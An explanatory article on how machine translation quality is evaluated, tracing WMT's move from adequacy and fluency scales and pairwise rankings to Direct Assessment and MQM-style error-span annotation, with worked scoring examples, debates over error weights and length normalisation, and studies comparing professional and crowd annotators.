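# Error-span evaluation in machine translation and its lessons for training language models on fine-grained feedback

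## How translations were scored before errors were marked

Machine translation evaluation measures how well a program has translated a text. For decades, evaluators mostly gave each translation an overall score or ranked several translations from best to worst. In error-span evaluation, which spread in the 2020s, an annotator marks the stretches of a translation that contain errors and grades how serious each error is. Researchers have since trained automatic metrics to mark errors in the same way, and have used the marks to train translation systems. Developers of language models have a related problem, because most of the human judgments they train on cover a whole output at once.

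### Many correct translations

A source text (the original) has many correct translations, and *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) points out that the full set is usually unknown. A program therefore can't check a translation against a single right answer, as it can with a sum. Evaluators have to either ask people how good a translation is or find a proxy for what people would say.

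The usual proxy for translation quality is similarity to a reference, a human translation of the same source. BLEU, for years the standard automatic metric, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. A good translation in different words therefore gets a poor score. Metrics of this kind can also favour one type of system over another. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports an evaluation in which the company SYSTRAN's entries, which were built on hand-written rules, took 32% of the first places awarded by human judges and 2% of those awarded by automatic metrics.

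That evaluation was part of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Research groups submit systems, all the systems translate the same test set, and the organisers collect human judgments to rank them. A companion task tests automatic metrics against the same judgments at two levels. At system level, a metric has to rank the systems correctly by their average scores. At segment level, it has to rank different translations of a single segment, which is a sentence or a paragraph. The segment-level task is harder because the metric's mistakes don't average out.

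Kendall's tau is a common measure of success at either level. Suppose four systems, A, B, C and D, translate the same segment, and human judges place them in that order, best first. Four translations make six pairs. A metric that orders them A, C, B, D agrees with the judges on five pairs (concordant) and reverses one, B and C (discordant). Then:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant) = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

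Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random scoring gives about 0. WMT has changed its rule for ties several times. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) leaves out pairs that the judges tied. Pairs that only the metric tied stay in the denominator but add nothing to the numerator. A metric that gave B and C the same score would therefore get 5/6, or 0.83, which is between the scores it would get for ranking the pair wrongly and correctly.

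### Adequacy and fluency scales, 2006 and 2007

WMT's first human evaluation used two five-point scales: adequacy, from "None" to "All Meaning", and fluency, from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English". The judges, mostly the competitors themselves, saw five systems' translations of a sentence on one screen and rated each one on both scales. They had no instructions beyond the scale labels.

The scores depended heavily on who gave them. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, found that one judge's average fluency score was 2.33 and another's was 3.67. English–German translations got higher human scores than English–French ones, although their BLEU scores were half as high, and Koehn and Monz attributed this to the different judges. They also noticed that judges used the scales to rank translations against each other.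 A judge tended to give 5, 4 and 3 to one perfect translation and two flawed ones, but 4, 3 and 2 to three muddled ones, so a 4 could mean very different things. Koehn and Monz corrected for this by shifting the scores, first so that every judge averaged 3, and then so that every judge's scores for a given sentence averaged 0.

If judges were already comparing translations when they used the scales, it made sense to ask them for rankings directly. The 2007 organisers tried ranking alongside the old scales and measured how well judges agreed under each method. They used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

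| Task (WMT 2007) | Kappa between annotators | Kappa for one annotator, repeated | Average time per sentence or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Adequacy score | 0.226 | 0.468 | (as above) |
| Ranking whole sentences | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking highlighted phrases | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds |

Two annotators gave a translation the same adequacy score only 38% of the time. Fluency and adequacy scores also correlated so strongly that Callison-Burch and colleagues doubted whether people could separate the two, and recommended ranking translations instead. WMT dropped the fluency and adequacy scales in 2008.

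The last row of the table describes an early method similar to error-span annotation. Software parsed the source sentence, picked out phrases of up to 15 words, and highlighted the matching words in each translation. Annotators ranked only the highlighted parts. They agreed more and finished sooner, presumably because a short phrase gave them less to judge. But the software chose the phrases, and only from those it could align across all the translations, so the method could not show where in a sentence the errors were.

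### Ranking, 2008 to 2016

For the next nine years WMT's official results came from ranking. An annotator saw the source, the reference and up to five anonymous outputs, and ranked the outputs, with ties allowed. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, described this as a variant of asking which of two translations is better. The organisers accordingly split each ranking of five outputs into ten pairs, each marked better, worse or equal. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, turned 32,499 ranking tasks into 569,287 pairwise comparisons, more than ten per task because different systems often produced identical output. They then used TrueSkill, an algorithm first built to rate players of online games, to infer each system's strength from its wins and losses.

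Machine translation therefore ran on pairwise preferences for most of a decade before giving them up. There were several reasons.

Comparisons discard the size of a difference. A translation that is better by one comma gets the same win as one whose rival is unintelligible. A win also doesn't show that a translation is good, since its rival may have been terrible. Ondřej Bojar and other researchers had reported in 2011 that systems suffered unfairly when their translations often appeared on the screen next to strong competitors. Agreement between annotators, the original argument for ranking, showed no sign of improving. Average kappa was 0.330 in 2012, 0.260 in 2013, 0.405 in 2015 and 0.357 in 2016. These figures are only loosely comparable with the table above, because the organisers had changed how they estimated chance agreement since 2007.

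### Direct Assessment, from 2017

Direct Assessment (DA) went back to absolute scores, but with a finer scale and much stricter checks on annotators. WMT tested it in 2016 alongside the official ranking.

In a DA session of that period, an annotator scored a batch of 100 translations, one per screen. Each screen showed the reference and a single system's output, both in the target language. The source did not appear, so the annotator needed only one language. The annotator moved a slider to rate how adequately the output expressed the meaning of the reference. The slider ran from 0 to 100 but had marks only at the two ends and the quarter points.

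Some of the 100 items were included to test whether the annotator was paying attention. The organisers took a real output, replaced a run of words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference text, and hid both versions in the batch. An attentive annotator would score the damaged version lower. If a statistical test found no significant difference between an annotator's scores for the damaged and genuine versions, the organisers threw out all of that person's work. Of 1,307 crowd workers who judged adequacy in 2016, 735 passed, and about half of the 341,520 assessments were kept. Of those who passed, 98% also scored exact repeats consistently.

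Next came standardising, which deals with the strict and lenient judges of 2006. From each score the organisers subtracted that annotator's own average, and they divided the result by that annotator's standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores):

z = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

Two annotators might both give a translation 70. The first annotator's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, so the 70 becomes −1, which is below average for that annotator. The second annotator's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, so the same 70 becomes +1. A system's final score is the mean of these standardized scores over its translations.

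Standardising assumes that annotators saw translations of roughly equal quality on average. An annotator who happened to get a batch of excellent translations looks lenient, and the formula lowers their scores. When systems score close together, this correction can decide their ranking. In the WMT 2020 Chinese–English scores that Freitag and colleagues reprint, DeepMind's system had the highest raw average, 77.96, but came sixth after standardising. VolcTrans, half a point behind it on raw scores, went from fifth to first.

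In the 2016 trial, DA scores for the seven language pairs tested correlated with the official ranking scores at between 0.92 and 0.997, even though researchers did the ranking and crowd workers did the DA. In *Direct Assessment*, slides for that year's conference, Graham (2016) conservatively estimated that DA would need half the annotation time. WMT made DA its official method in 2017.

A correlation of 0.997 means that comparisons and DA scores put the systems in practically the same order. WMT switched to DA because it was cheaper, needed no bilingual annotators, avoided the effect of neighbouring translations and gave a score on an absolute scale, not because comparisons had picked the wrong winners. The trial could not show whether annotators agreed more under DA, because kappa does not work on a 100-point scale.

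A single DA score is noisy, and WMT needed 15 per translation for a reliable segment-level score. In 2017 it could not collect that many for five of the language pairs. So Bojar and colleagues turned the scores back into comparisons, counting one translation as better than another only if its score was more than 25 points higher. For English–Czech this kept 32,810 of 67,404 translation pairs. WMT was therefore still using pairwise preferences to test metrics after it had stopped using them to rank systems.

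In 2022, WMT added written descriptions of quality levels to the 0–100 slider, adapting them from the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), a 0-to-6 scale that Freitag and colleagues had used. On that scale, a 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 means that most of the meaning survives with a few grammar mistakes, a 2 means that significant parts are missing, and a 0 means nonsense. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) report in *Error Span Annotation* that the descriptions increased agreement between annotators. The descriptions also addressed a problem the organisers had observed in 2007, when judges without guidelines made up their own rules of thumb. Variance still remained high, and telling close systems apart took many annotations.

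### What one number hides

Suppose a German leaflet tells patients not to take a tablet before eating. One system translates this as "Take the tablet before eating," and another as "Not take you the tablet before the eating." The first translation is fluent but reverses the instruction, while the second is hard to read but a patient could follow it safely. An annotator could reasonably give each of them 40 out of 100. A developer who saw only those scores could not tell that the first system needs work on negation and the second on word order.

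In the 2016 DA trial, raters scored fluency separately from adequacy. For Russian–English, a rule-based system from the company PROMT and the University of Edinburgh's neural system scored close together on adequacy, averaging 72.1 and 71.1, but far apart on fluency, averaging 63.8 and 74.3. From 2017 the official score covered only adequacy, so it would not have shown a difference like that.

A second scale recovers some of this, but it still does not locate any error. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) locates errors by having trained annotators mark each one with a category and a severity. The cheaper Error Span Annotation (ESA) and its contrastive form, cESA, also locate errors. The change of method also substantially changed the order of the systems when Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in WMT 2020 output.

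### Reward models and pairwise preferences

A reward model scores a language model's outputs, and training then makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly build reward models from pairwise preferences, for which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. TrueSkill did something similar for WMT, but it had to rate only a dozen or so systems per language pair, while a reward model has to rate any text, including text unlike anything the annotators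 saw. Each comparison provides very little information. If a 400-word response loses because of one false sentence, the data record only that it lost. The reward model can learn the cause only from many other comparisons, and it may instead learn to favour something that merely tends to accompany winning, such as length. An error span would identify the false sentence, and a severity grade would record how much it mattered.

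## Defining errors and computing a score from them

To score a translation by its errors, someone has to decide which faults count and how many points to deduct for each. Translation companies were already doing this in the 1990s. A reviewer logged errors on a scorecard, a formula turned the counts into a percentage, and the client used the percentage to accept or reject the work. Two scorecards became common: the LISA QA Model, which came from a trade association and had 25 error types, and SAE J2450, which had seven and covered car service manuals. Companies kept altering them to suit particular jobs. As Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) point out in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a score of 99% on one version might then be equivalent to 93% on another.

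### The MQM catalogue

Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt developed MQM at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence as part of the EU-funded project QTLaunchPad. A second EU project, QT21, continued the work until 2018. MQM is a catalogue of error types from which people build their own scorecards. By October 2014 it listed 114 types in a hierarchy, so an evaluator who only needs to check grammar overall can use "Grammar" and ignore its subtypes.

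Which errors to count depends on what the translation is for. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013) give the example of subtitles. A missing phrase is normally an error, but subtitles have to fit on a screen, so a subtitle scorecard might count an omission only when it makes the film hard to follow.

The 2013 paper also gives a default formula:

penalty = (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / word count

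A critical error here is one that makes part of the text unfit for its purpose. Lommel and colleagues borrowed the weights from the LISA model and said it was unresolved whether those weights were valid in general.

### The 2021 version

Machine translation researchers mostly use a version of MQM that Freitag and colleagues defined in 2021 to study WMT 2020 output. It has five main error categories.

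| Category | Faults it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslation, omission, added content, text left untranslated |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that are non-standard, wrong for the context or inconsistent |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong formats for dates, times, names, addresses, currencies and telephone numbers |

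The annotator reads a whole document in order, with the source and the translation on the same screen. They judge each phrase in context, accepting one that looks odd alone but suits the document and marking one that would be fine elsewhere but is wrong here. For each error, the annotator highlights the words and picks a category and one of three severities. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it is in a prominent place. A reader would notice a minor error but not be misled by it. The third severity, neutral, is for the annotator's own preferences and doesn't affect the score.

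Two mistranslated words count as two errors, even in the same sentence. If several errors fall on the same stretch of text, the annotator marks only the most severe. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the five worst if there are more. After a pilot run, Freitag and colleagues added a "non-translation" tag for segments so garbled that nobody could reliably pick out separate errors. The tag covers the whole segment and rules out any other mark.

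They left out "critical" because its definition usually depends on the application. A wrong dosage is critical in a leaflet for patients, but a general test set has no single purpose against which to judge the damage. They expected annotators to find it easier to separate true errors from imperfections than to separate bad errors from very bad ones. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), which adapts MQM to Korean, drops the level for the same reason.

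The weights are as follows.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its points, averaged over the annotators who marked it, and a system's score is the average over its segments. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 25, the worst possible. A segment with five major errors scores 25, the same as gibberish. The length of a highlighted span does not affect the score.

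Minor punctuation errors get a low weight because most of them, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, don't change the meaning and are easy for software to fix. They made up a fifth of all the errors marked in the English–German data, but with the low weight they contributed under 2% of the machine systems' penalty points. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", still counts as major and adds 5 penalty points.

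Researchers at Google still compute MQM scores this way, according to Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) in *MQM Re-Annotation*. But "MQM score" can mean other things, and *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) describes two scales in the WMT 2022 data alone. The English–German and Chinese–English scores, mostly from Google, run from −25 to 0. The English–Russian scores, from the company Unbabel, start at 100 for a perfect translation and have no lower limit.

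### A worked example

Take the German instruction "Schalten Sie das Gerät aus, bevor Sie den Filter wechseln." It means "Switch the device off before you change the filter." Suppose a system produces this:

"Switch the device on before you changes the filter ."

An annotator would mark three errors.

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
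| "changes" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

Most of the score depends on one decision about severity. If two annotators agree on these marks but a third grades "on" as minor, that annotator's total is 2.1 and the segment's average falls to about 4.8.

The score also depends on the weight given to major errors. With a weight of 10, the same marks give 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1. Raising the weight increases the scores of all systems that make major errors, but it can also change their ranking, which matters more. For example, a museum notice two segments long might have two translations. Translation X has one error, the wrong closing day. Translation Y gets every fact right but has seven small errors of grammar and style, four in the first segment and three in the second.

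| | Errors | Total with major = 5 | Total with major = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation X | 1 major | 5 | 10 |
| Translation Y | 7 minor | 7 | 7 |

X wins when a major error has a weight of 5, but Y wins when the weight is 10. A reversal like this needs at least two segments. Each segment can have at most five marked errors, and at a weight of 5, five minor errors can equal one major error but not exceed it.

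### Choosing the weights

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. For each major weight, they recomputed the ranking of the systems on random samples of the data to see how much it changed. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart.

That is a sensible way to pick a number, but a stable ranking is only one that would probably come out the same again, which is not evidence that a mistranslation is five times as bad as a grammar slip. The same caveat applies to *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), which compared several sets of weights on translations of user-generated content and found that 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors were the most stable.

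Kocmi and colleagues could check the weights more directly because their annotators marked errors and then gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 100. The weights that best predicted the overall scores from the marks were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. This appears to support a weight of 5 strongly, but some of the agreement may come from a tutorial the annotators had completed first. It required them to set the slider to 80 for a sentence with one minor error and to 20 for a sentence with one major error, which are deductions of 20 and 80 points, a ratio of 4.

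The exact weight seems to matter little for ranking whole systems. Freitag and colleagues also ranked their ten sets of translations in each language direction by major errors alone, as a very large weight on major errors would do. In each direction, only one neighbouring pair changed places from the full-score ranking, and the pair's full scores were within 0.02 of each other. Scores for single segments are more sensitive to the weight, because one or two marks decide the whole score.

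Other groups have chosen quite different weights. The translation company Translated gives a major error only twice the weight of a minor one, according to *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022). WMT's 2026 guidelines describe four grades of severity, the lower two minor and the upper two major. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which describes an automatic error-marking system, adds up the grades, so the worst error lowers the score four times as much as the slightest. Errors of grades 1, 2 and 3 give a score of −6 under this method, while the 2021 weights would take off 7 points for them.

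### Problems with adding up errors

The 2021 formula does not adjust for length. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a segment with two major errors receives a penalty of 10 points. Duplicating both the source and the translation raises the penalty to 20, although the translation is no worse. The five-error cap limits this effect, but it also gives the same score of 25 to a long paragraph with five major errors and one with twelve.

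Segment length does not affect a comparison between two translations of the same segment, but it does affect averages. Long segments have more room for errors, so they have more influence on a system's score. For the same reason, a score from a test set of single sentences is not comparable with one from a test set of paragraphs.

A second difficulty is that one fault does not always produce one mark. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data into a computer. The German past tense here has two parts, at opposite ends of the phrase ("habe … eingegeben"), and the correct verb would change both. The annotator marked both parts, so one wrong verb counted twice. Conversely, two separate faults in the same words get only one mark under the 2021 rules. Adding up penalties treats errors as independent,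 but they often aren't. A system that misreads a sentence's subject may get the verb and pronouns wrong as a result.

Omissions are harder still, because annotators can't highlight words that aren't in the translation. They are also common. In the 2021 Chinese–English data they made up 8.6% of errors, and annotators graded 61% of them as major. Freitag and colleagues had annotators highlight the untranslated words in the source, which records exactly what is missing but leaves some spans in the source and others in the translation. Kocmi and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when the source is audio or video, so they put a "[MISSING]" tag after each translation for annotators to mark when something had been left out. The tag doesn't record what is missing or where it should have been. If "The dog ran outside" came out as "The ran outside", the annotator would mark the tag as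 a major error, and someone reading the annotations later would have to compare the two texts to find that "dog" was missing.

Some translations are poor even though they have no particular word to mark. The tutorial from Kocmi and colleagues includes a German sentence that is correct but unnatural. It required annotators to leave the sentence unmarked and set the overall score to about 70. The 2021 formula would give the same sentence a penalty of zero, which is a perfect score.

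The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale. No translation can score better than zero, so a graceful translation gets the same score as a merely correct one. This was a minor defect when most machine translations had obvious errors, but many no longer do. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that in expert annotations from 2022 and 2023, between 19.1% and 63.2% of translations had a zero penalty, depending on the dataset.

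The 2013 version of MQM gave translators credit for fixing mistakes in the source, but not for writing well. It subtracted the source's penalties from the translation's, so if the source had one minor fluency error per hundred words and the translation had none, the translation would score 101 out of 100. Freitag and colleagues let annotators mark errors in the source but did not count them in the score.

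### Adjusting for length

The obvious repair for the length problem is to divide by the number of words, as the 2013 formula did. *LQM* (2026), a recent scheme based on MQM, does this with weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / words), with a minimum of 0

The filter sentence has nine words. This scheme gives punctuation no discount, so the penalty is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the score is 22. Doubling the text gives 14 penalty points over 18 words, so the score is still 22. But dividing by length makes the scores of short segments very sensitive to single errors. One major error reduces the score of any segment of five words or fewer to 0, and one critical error does the same for any segment of 25 words or fewer.

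Some evidence also suggests that people don't judge this way. In the English–German data from Kocmi and colleagues, the number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with the annotator's overall score. When they divided the number by the segment's length, the correlation weakened to −0.37. Minor errors and omissions showed the same pattern. Annotators seem to have reacted more to the number of errors than to the rate per word.

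Translation companies had encountered a related problem with longer texts. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) quote a large buyer of translations whose formula allowed errors in proportion to length. The buyer's evaluators found it too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. They would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, whereas proportional scaling would require seven.

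The 2024 paper sets out three scoring models. The raw model subtracts the penalty per hundred words from 100. The calibrated model rescales the score so that the highest penalty a client accepts gives the pass mark. Suppose a client accepts up to 5 penalty points per 1,000 words and wants the pass mark to be 90. Those 5 points must lower the score by 10, so each point lowers it by 2. A 2,000-word sample with 14 points has 7 per 1,000 words, so it scores 100 − 7 × 2 = 86 and fails. The third model replaces this linear relationship between penalty and score with a curve, to match what the client described.

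Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025) work the curve out in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*. The number of penalty points that a client will accept in a text of x words is:

E(x) = a × ln(1 + bx)

The client sets the constants a and b by choosing acceptable point totals for two text lengths, and ln is the natural logarithm. In their example, the client accepts 2 points in 250 words and 5 points in 1,000 words, which gives a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288. The table compares this curve with a straight line through the 5-point limit at 1,000 words.

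| Words | Points allowed, straight line | Points allowed, curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 |

The evidence for the curve is a survey of quality managers at three large institutions, who said how many minor errors they would accept in samples of one to 20 pages. At all three, the acceptable number rose with length, but more and more slowly. Gladkoff and colleagues thought habit would produce a straight line, so they told the managers not to calculate or scale up from a known threshold. The survey is suggestive at best, because that instruction may have pushed the answers away from a straight line and the managers were not judging actual translations.

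The curve is also a tool for deciding whether a document passes, whereas WMT needs to rank systems, and most of its segments are far shorter than anything in the survey. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues argue that error counts can't give a reliable score for a sample under about 250 words, and that scores for single sentences make no sense at all. One of their reasons is that one page may not be typical of a long document. This doesn't matter when comparing two translations of a particular segment, because only that segment is being judged. Their other reason, which does apply, is that two trained linguists often disagree about the same error, and a single segment has too few other marks for the disagreement to average out.

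## Choosing annotators and giving them time

Annotators can follow the same error-marking rules and still produce very different scores. An evaluation therefore depends on who marks the errors, how long they spend, and which translations each of them sees.

### The 2021 expert study

Freitag and colleagues tested whether WMT's rankings would hold up if professional translators judged the translations. They took two news test sets from WMT 2020, English–German (1,418 segments) and Chinese–English (2,000 segments), and chose ten translations of each. Humans wrote three of the English–German translations and two of the Chinese–English ones. The rest came from machine systems, including all of WMT's top performers.

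Six professionals per language pair marked errors under MQM. Three of the six worked on each document, and the researchers rotated through all 20 possible trios. Each of the three marked all ten translations of the document, in random order and without knowing where they came from. In total, each annotator marked about 7,000 segments for English–German or 10,000 for Chinese–English.

This differed from WMT's evaluation in both the annotators and the task. To separate the effects of the two, Freitag and colleagues also collected scores on the 0-to-6 SQM scale, once from crowd workers and once from a second group of professionals.

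| Evaluation | Task | Raters, English–German | Raters, Chinese–English | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | Score from 0 to 100 | 100 researchers and translators | 115 crowd workers | 0.47 and 0.86 |
| Crowd SQM | Score from 0 to 6 | 276 crowd workers | 70 crowd workers | 1 |
| Professional SQM | Score from 0 to 6 | 6 professionals | 6 professionals | 3 |
| MQM | Mark errors | 6 professionals | 6 professionals | 3 |

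WMT's averages are below 1 because it threw out ratings from people who failed its quality checks. It also rated only some documents for each system, and the selection varied between systems. For Chinese–English, its crowd workers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source.

### Changes in the rankings

The table shows where each English–German translation came in the four evaluations.

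| Translation | WMT | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
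| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Human-P moved furthest, from last place to third. Linguists had made it by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could, changing both vocabulary and sentence structure. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, while professionals could see that the unusual wording was correct. They add that MQM annotators must identify an error before deducting points, which keeps them from penalizing a translation merely for being unexpected.

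That explanation fits only part of the table. WMT's researchers and translators ranked Human-P last, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Its poor WMT result may be partly due to which documents happened to be rated, since WMT averaged less than half a rating per segment for this language pair.

For Chinese–English, the MQM annotators gave the two human translations 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, and the best machine system, VolcTrans, 5.03. WMT's crowd workers had scored only one of the human translations, Human-B, and ranked it last of nine. DiDi's system fell from second place at WMT to ninth under MQM. The MQM scores are evidence against the claim, made by some researchers in 2018, that machine translation of Chinese news was as good as human translation.

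At system level, the WMT and MQM scores for Chinese–English correlated negatively, but only because Human-B was included. Across the eight machine systems alone, the published scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3, so WMT's raters were a poor guide to the order of the machine systems but did not systematically reverse it.

### Automatic metrics against WMT's human scores

Freitag and colleagues also re-tested the automatic metrics submitted to WMT 2020 and found that almost all of them agreed with MQM more closely than WMT's human scores did. On the seven English–German machine systems, the WMT ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.33 with the MQM ranking, while the metrics averaged 0.64. On the eight Chinese–English systems, the figures were 0.29 and 0.44.

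These numbers are rough because there are so few systems that one reversed pair changes tau by nearly 0.1 for English–German. The result also holds only for machine output. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the metrics' average tau with MQM fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English, both lower than their agreement with WMT's scores on the same outputs. The metrics ordered the machine systems fairly well but did not rank human translations clearly ahead of them, whereas professionals did.

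### Expertise or error marking?

The two rounds of SQM scores make it possible to compare raters and tasks separately. Moving from crowd SQM to professional SQM changes the raters but not the task, and moving from there to MQM changes the task while keeping the same level of expertise. The table shows how many pairs of translations each evaluation ranked in the opposite order to MQM.

| Evaluation | English–German | Chinese–English |
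|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd SQM | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professional SQM | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

For Chinese–English, replacing crowd workers with professionals removed all 18 reversals. Asking professionals to mark errors then changed the ranking only by breaking a tie. So most of the change in system rankings seems to have come from the annotators' expertise. Freitag and colleagues similarly concluded that SQM ratings from professionals would be good enough for a campaign like WMT's.

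The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one, so part of the improvement may be due to averaging. For English–German, the biggest drop came between the WMT and crowd SQM scores, even though the crowd raters were less qualified. The crowd workers scored every system on the full test set, whereas WMT had scored different systems on different documents. This difference in coverage may have mattered more than who the raters were.

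Marking errors left the professionals' ranking almost unchanged. The comparison also uses MQM as the standard, so it can't show that marking errors makes a ranking more accurate.

Professional SQM and MQM agreed less closely on single segments, with a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5. Perhaps marking errors makes people judge a segment more carefully, or perhaps both sets of scores are noisy for single segments and the noise cancels out over a whole test set. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

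Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is also needed to separate systems of similar quality. Their example is the Chinese–English systems from Tencent and DiDi, which are only 0.04 points apart on professional SQM but 0.29 apart on MQM (5.19 and 5.48). However, the eight machine systems span 0.14 points on SQM and 0.82 on MQM. MQM therefore has a small advantage at best, since the gap is 35% of the range on MQM and 29% on SQM.

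The marks clearly show which kinds of error lower a system's score. In English–German, Tohoku's system lost fewer points per segment than eTranslation's to accuracy errors (1.19 versus 1.48) but slightly more to fluency errors (0.30 versus 0.25).

### How many ratings a ranking needs

Professional annotators are expensive, so Freitag and colleagues used their data to simulate smaller studies. They estimated how many ratings per system a study would need for its ranking to have, on average, a tau of 0.9 with the ranking from the full data. With ten systems, a tau of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. Reaching it took 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

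Ten systems would therefore need 9,510 and 37,200 ratings. Per system, the Chinese–English figure is nearly twice the number of segments in the test set, so a study of that size would need either a longer test set or repeat ratings. That figure is probably higher mainly because the Chinese–English systems were closer together relative to the size of their scores. WMT had collected only about 670 and 1,720 ratings per system, from less expert raters.

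The choice of segments also matters. With the total fixed at 900 ratings, the simulated rankings were more accurate when annotators rated three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they rated longer stretches of fewer documents.

### The RATE study

The 2021 study compared professionals with crowd workers. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) asked whether choosing annotators more carefully and giving them far more time would change the results again. All but one of these researchers work at Yandex, a Russian technology company whose translation system was among those they evaluated.

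The researchers took 497 English segments from WMT 2024 and eight Russian translations of each: one human reference and the outputs of seven of the top machine systems. They selected thirteen professional translators using a post-editing test, which required candidates to analyse context and check facts, and then an interview. The translators marked errors under a new protocol, RATE.

RATE has fewer error categories than MQM. Four concern meaning (mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation and omission) and six concern form, including grammar, fluency and style. Severity runs from 1 (a debatable choice that many translators would accept) to 5 (a critical error). After marking the errors, the annotator scores the segment's accuracy and fluency separately, each from 0 to 100.

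The RATE score is the sum of the severities. If an annotator gave the three errors in the earlier filter sentence severities of 5, 2 and 2, the RATE score would be 9. The researchers also convert the marks into an MQM-style score by counting severities 4 and 5 as major errors, worth 5 points each, and 2 and 3 as minor errors, worth 1 point each. The same sentence would get 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

For comparison, a second group annotated the same translations under ESA, the cheaper protocol WMT used that year. ESA annotators label errors only by severity, then give an overall score. The second group were in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with certified advanced English but not necessarily trained in translation.

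| | WMT annotators | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment and translation | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by error penalty | 4 | 5 | 8 |

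The last two rows show how finely each set of annotations separates the eight translations into groups, where translations in the same group do not differ significantly. On error penalties, RATE put each translation in its own group.

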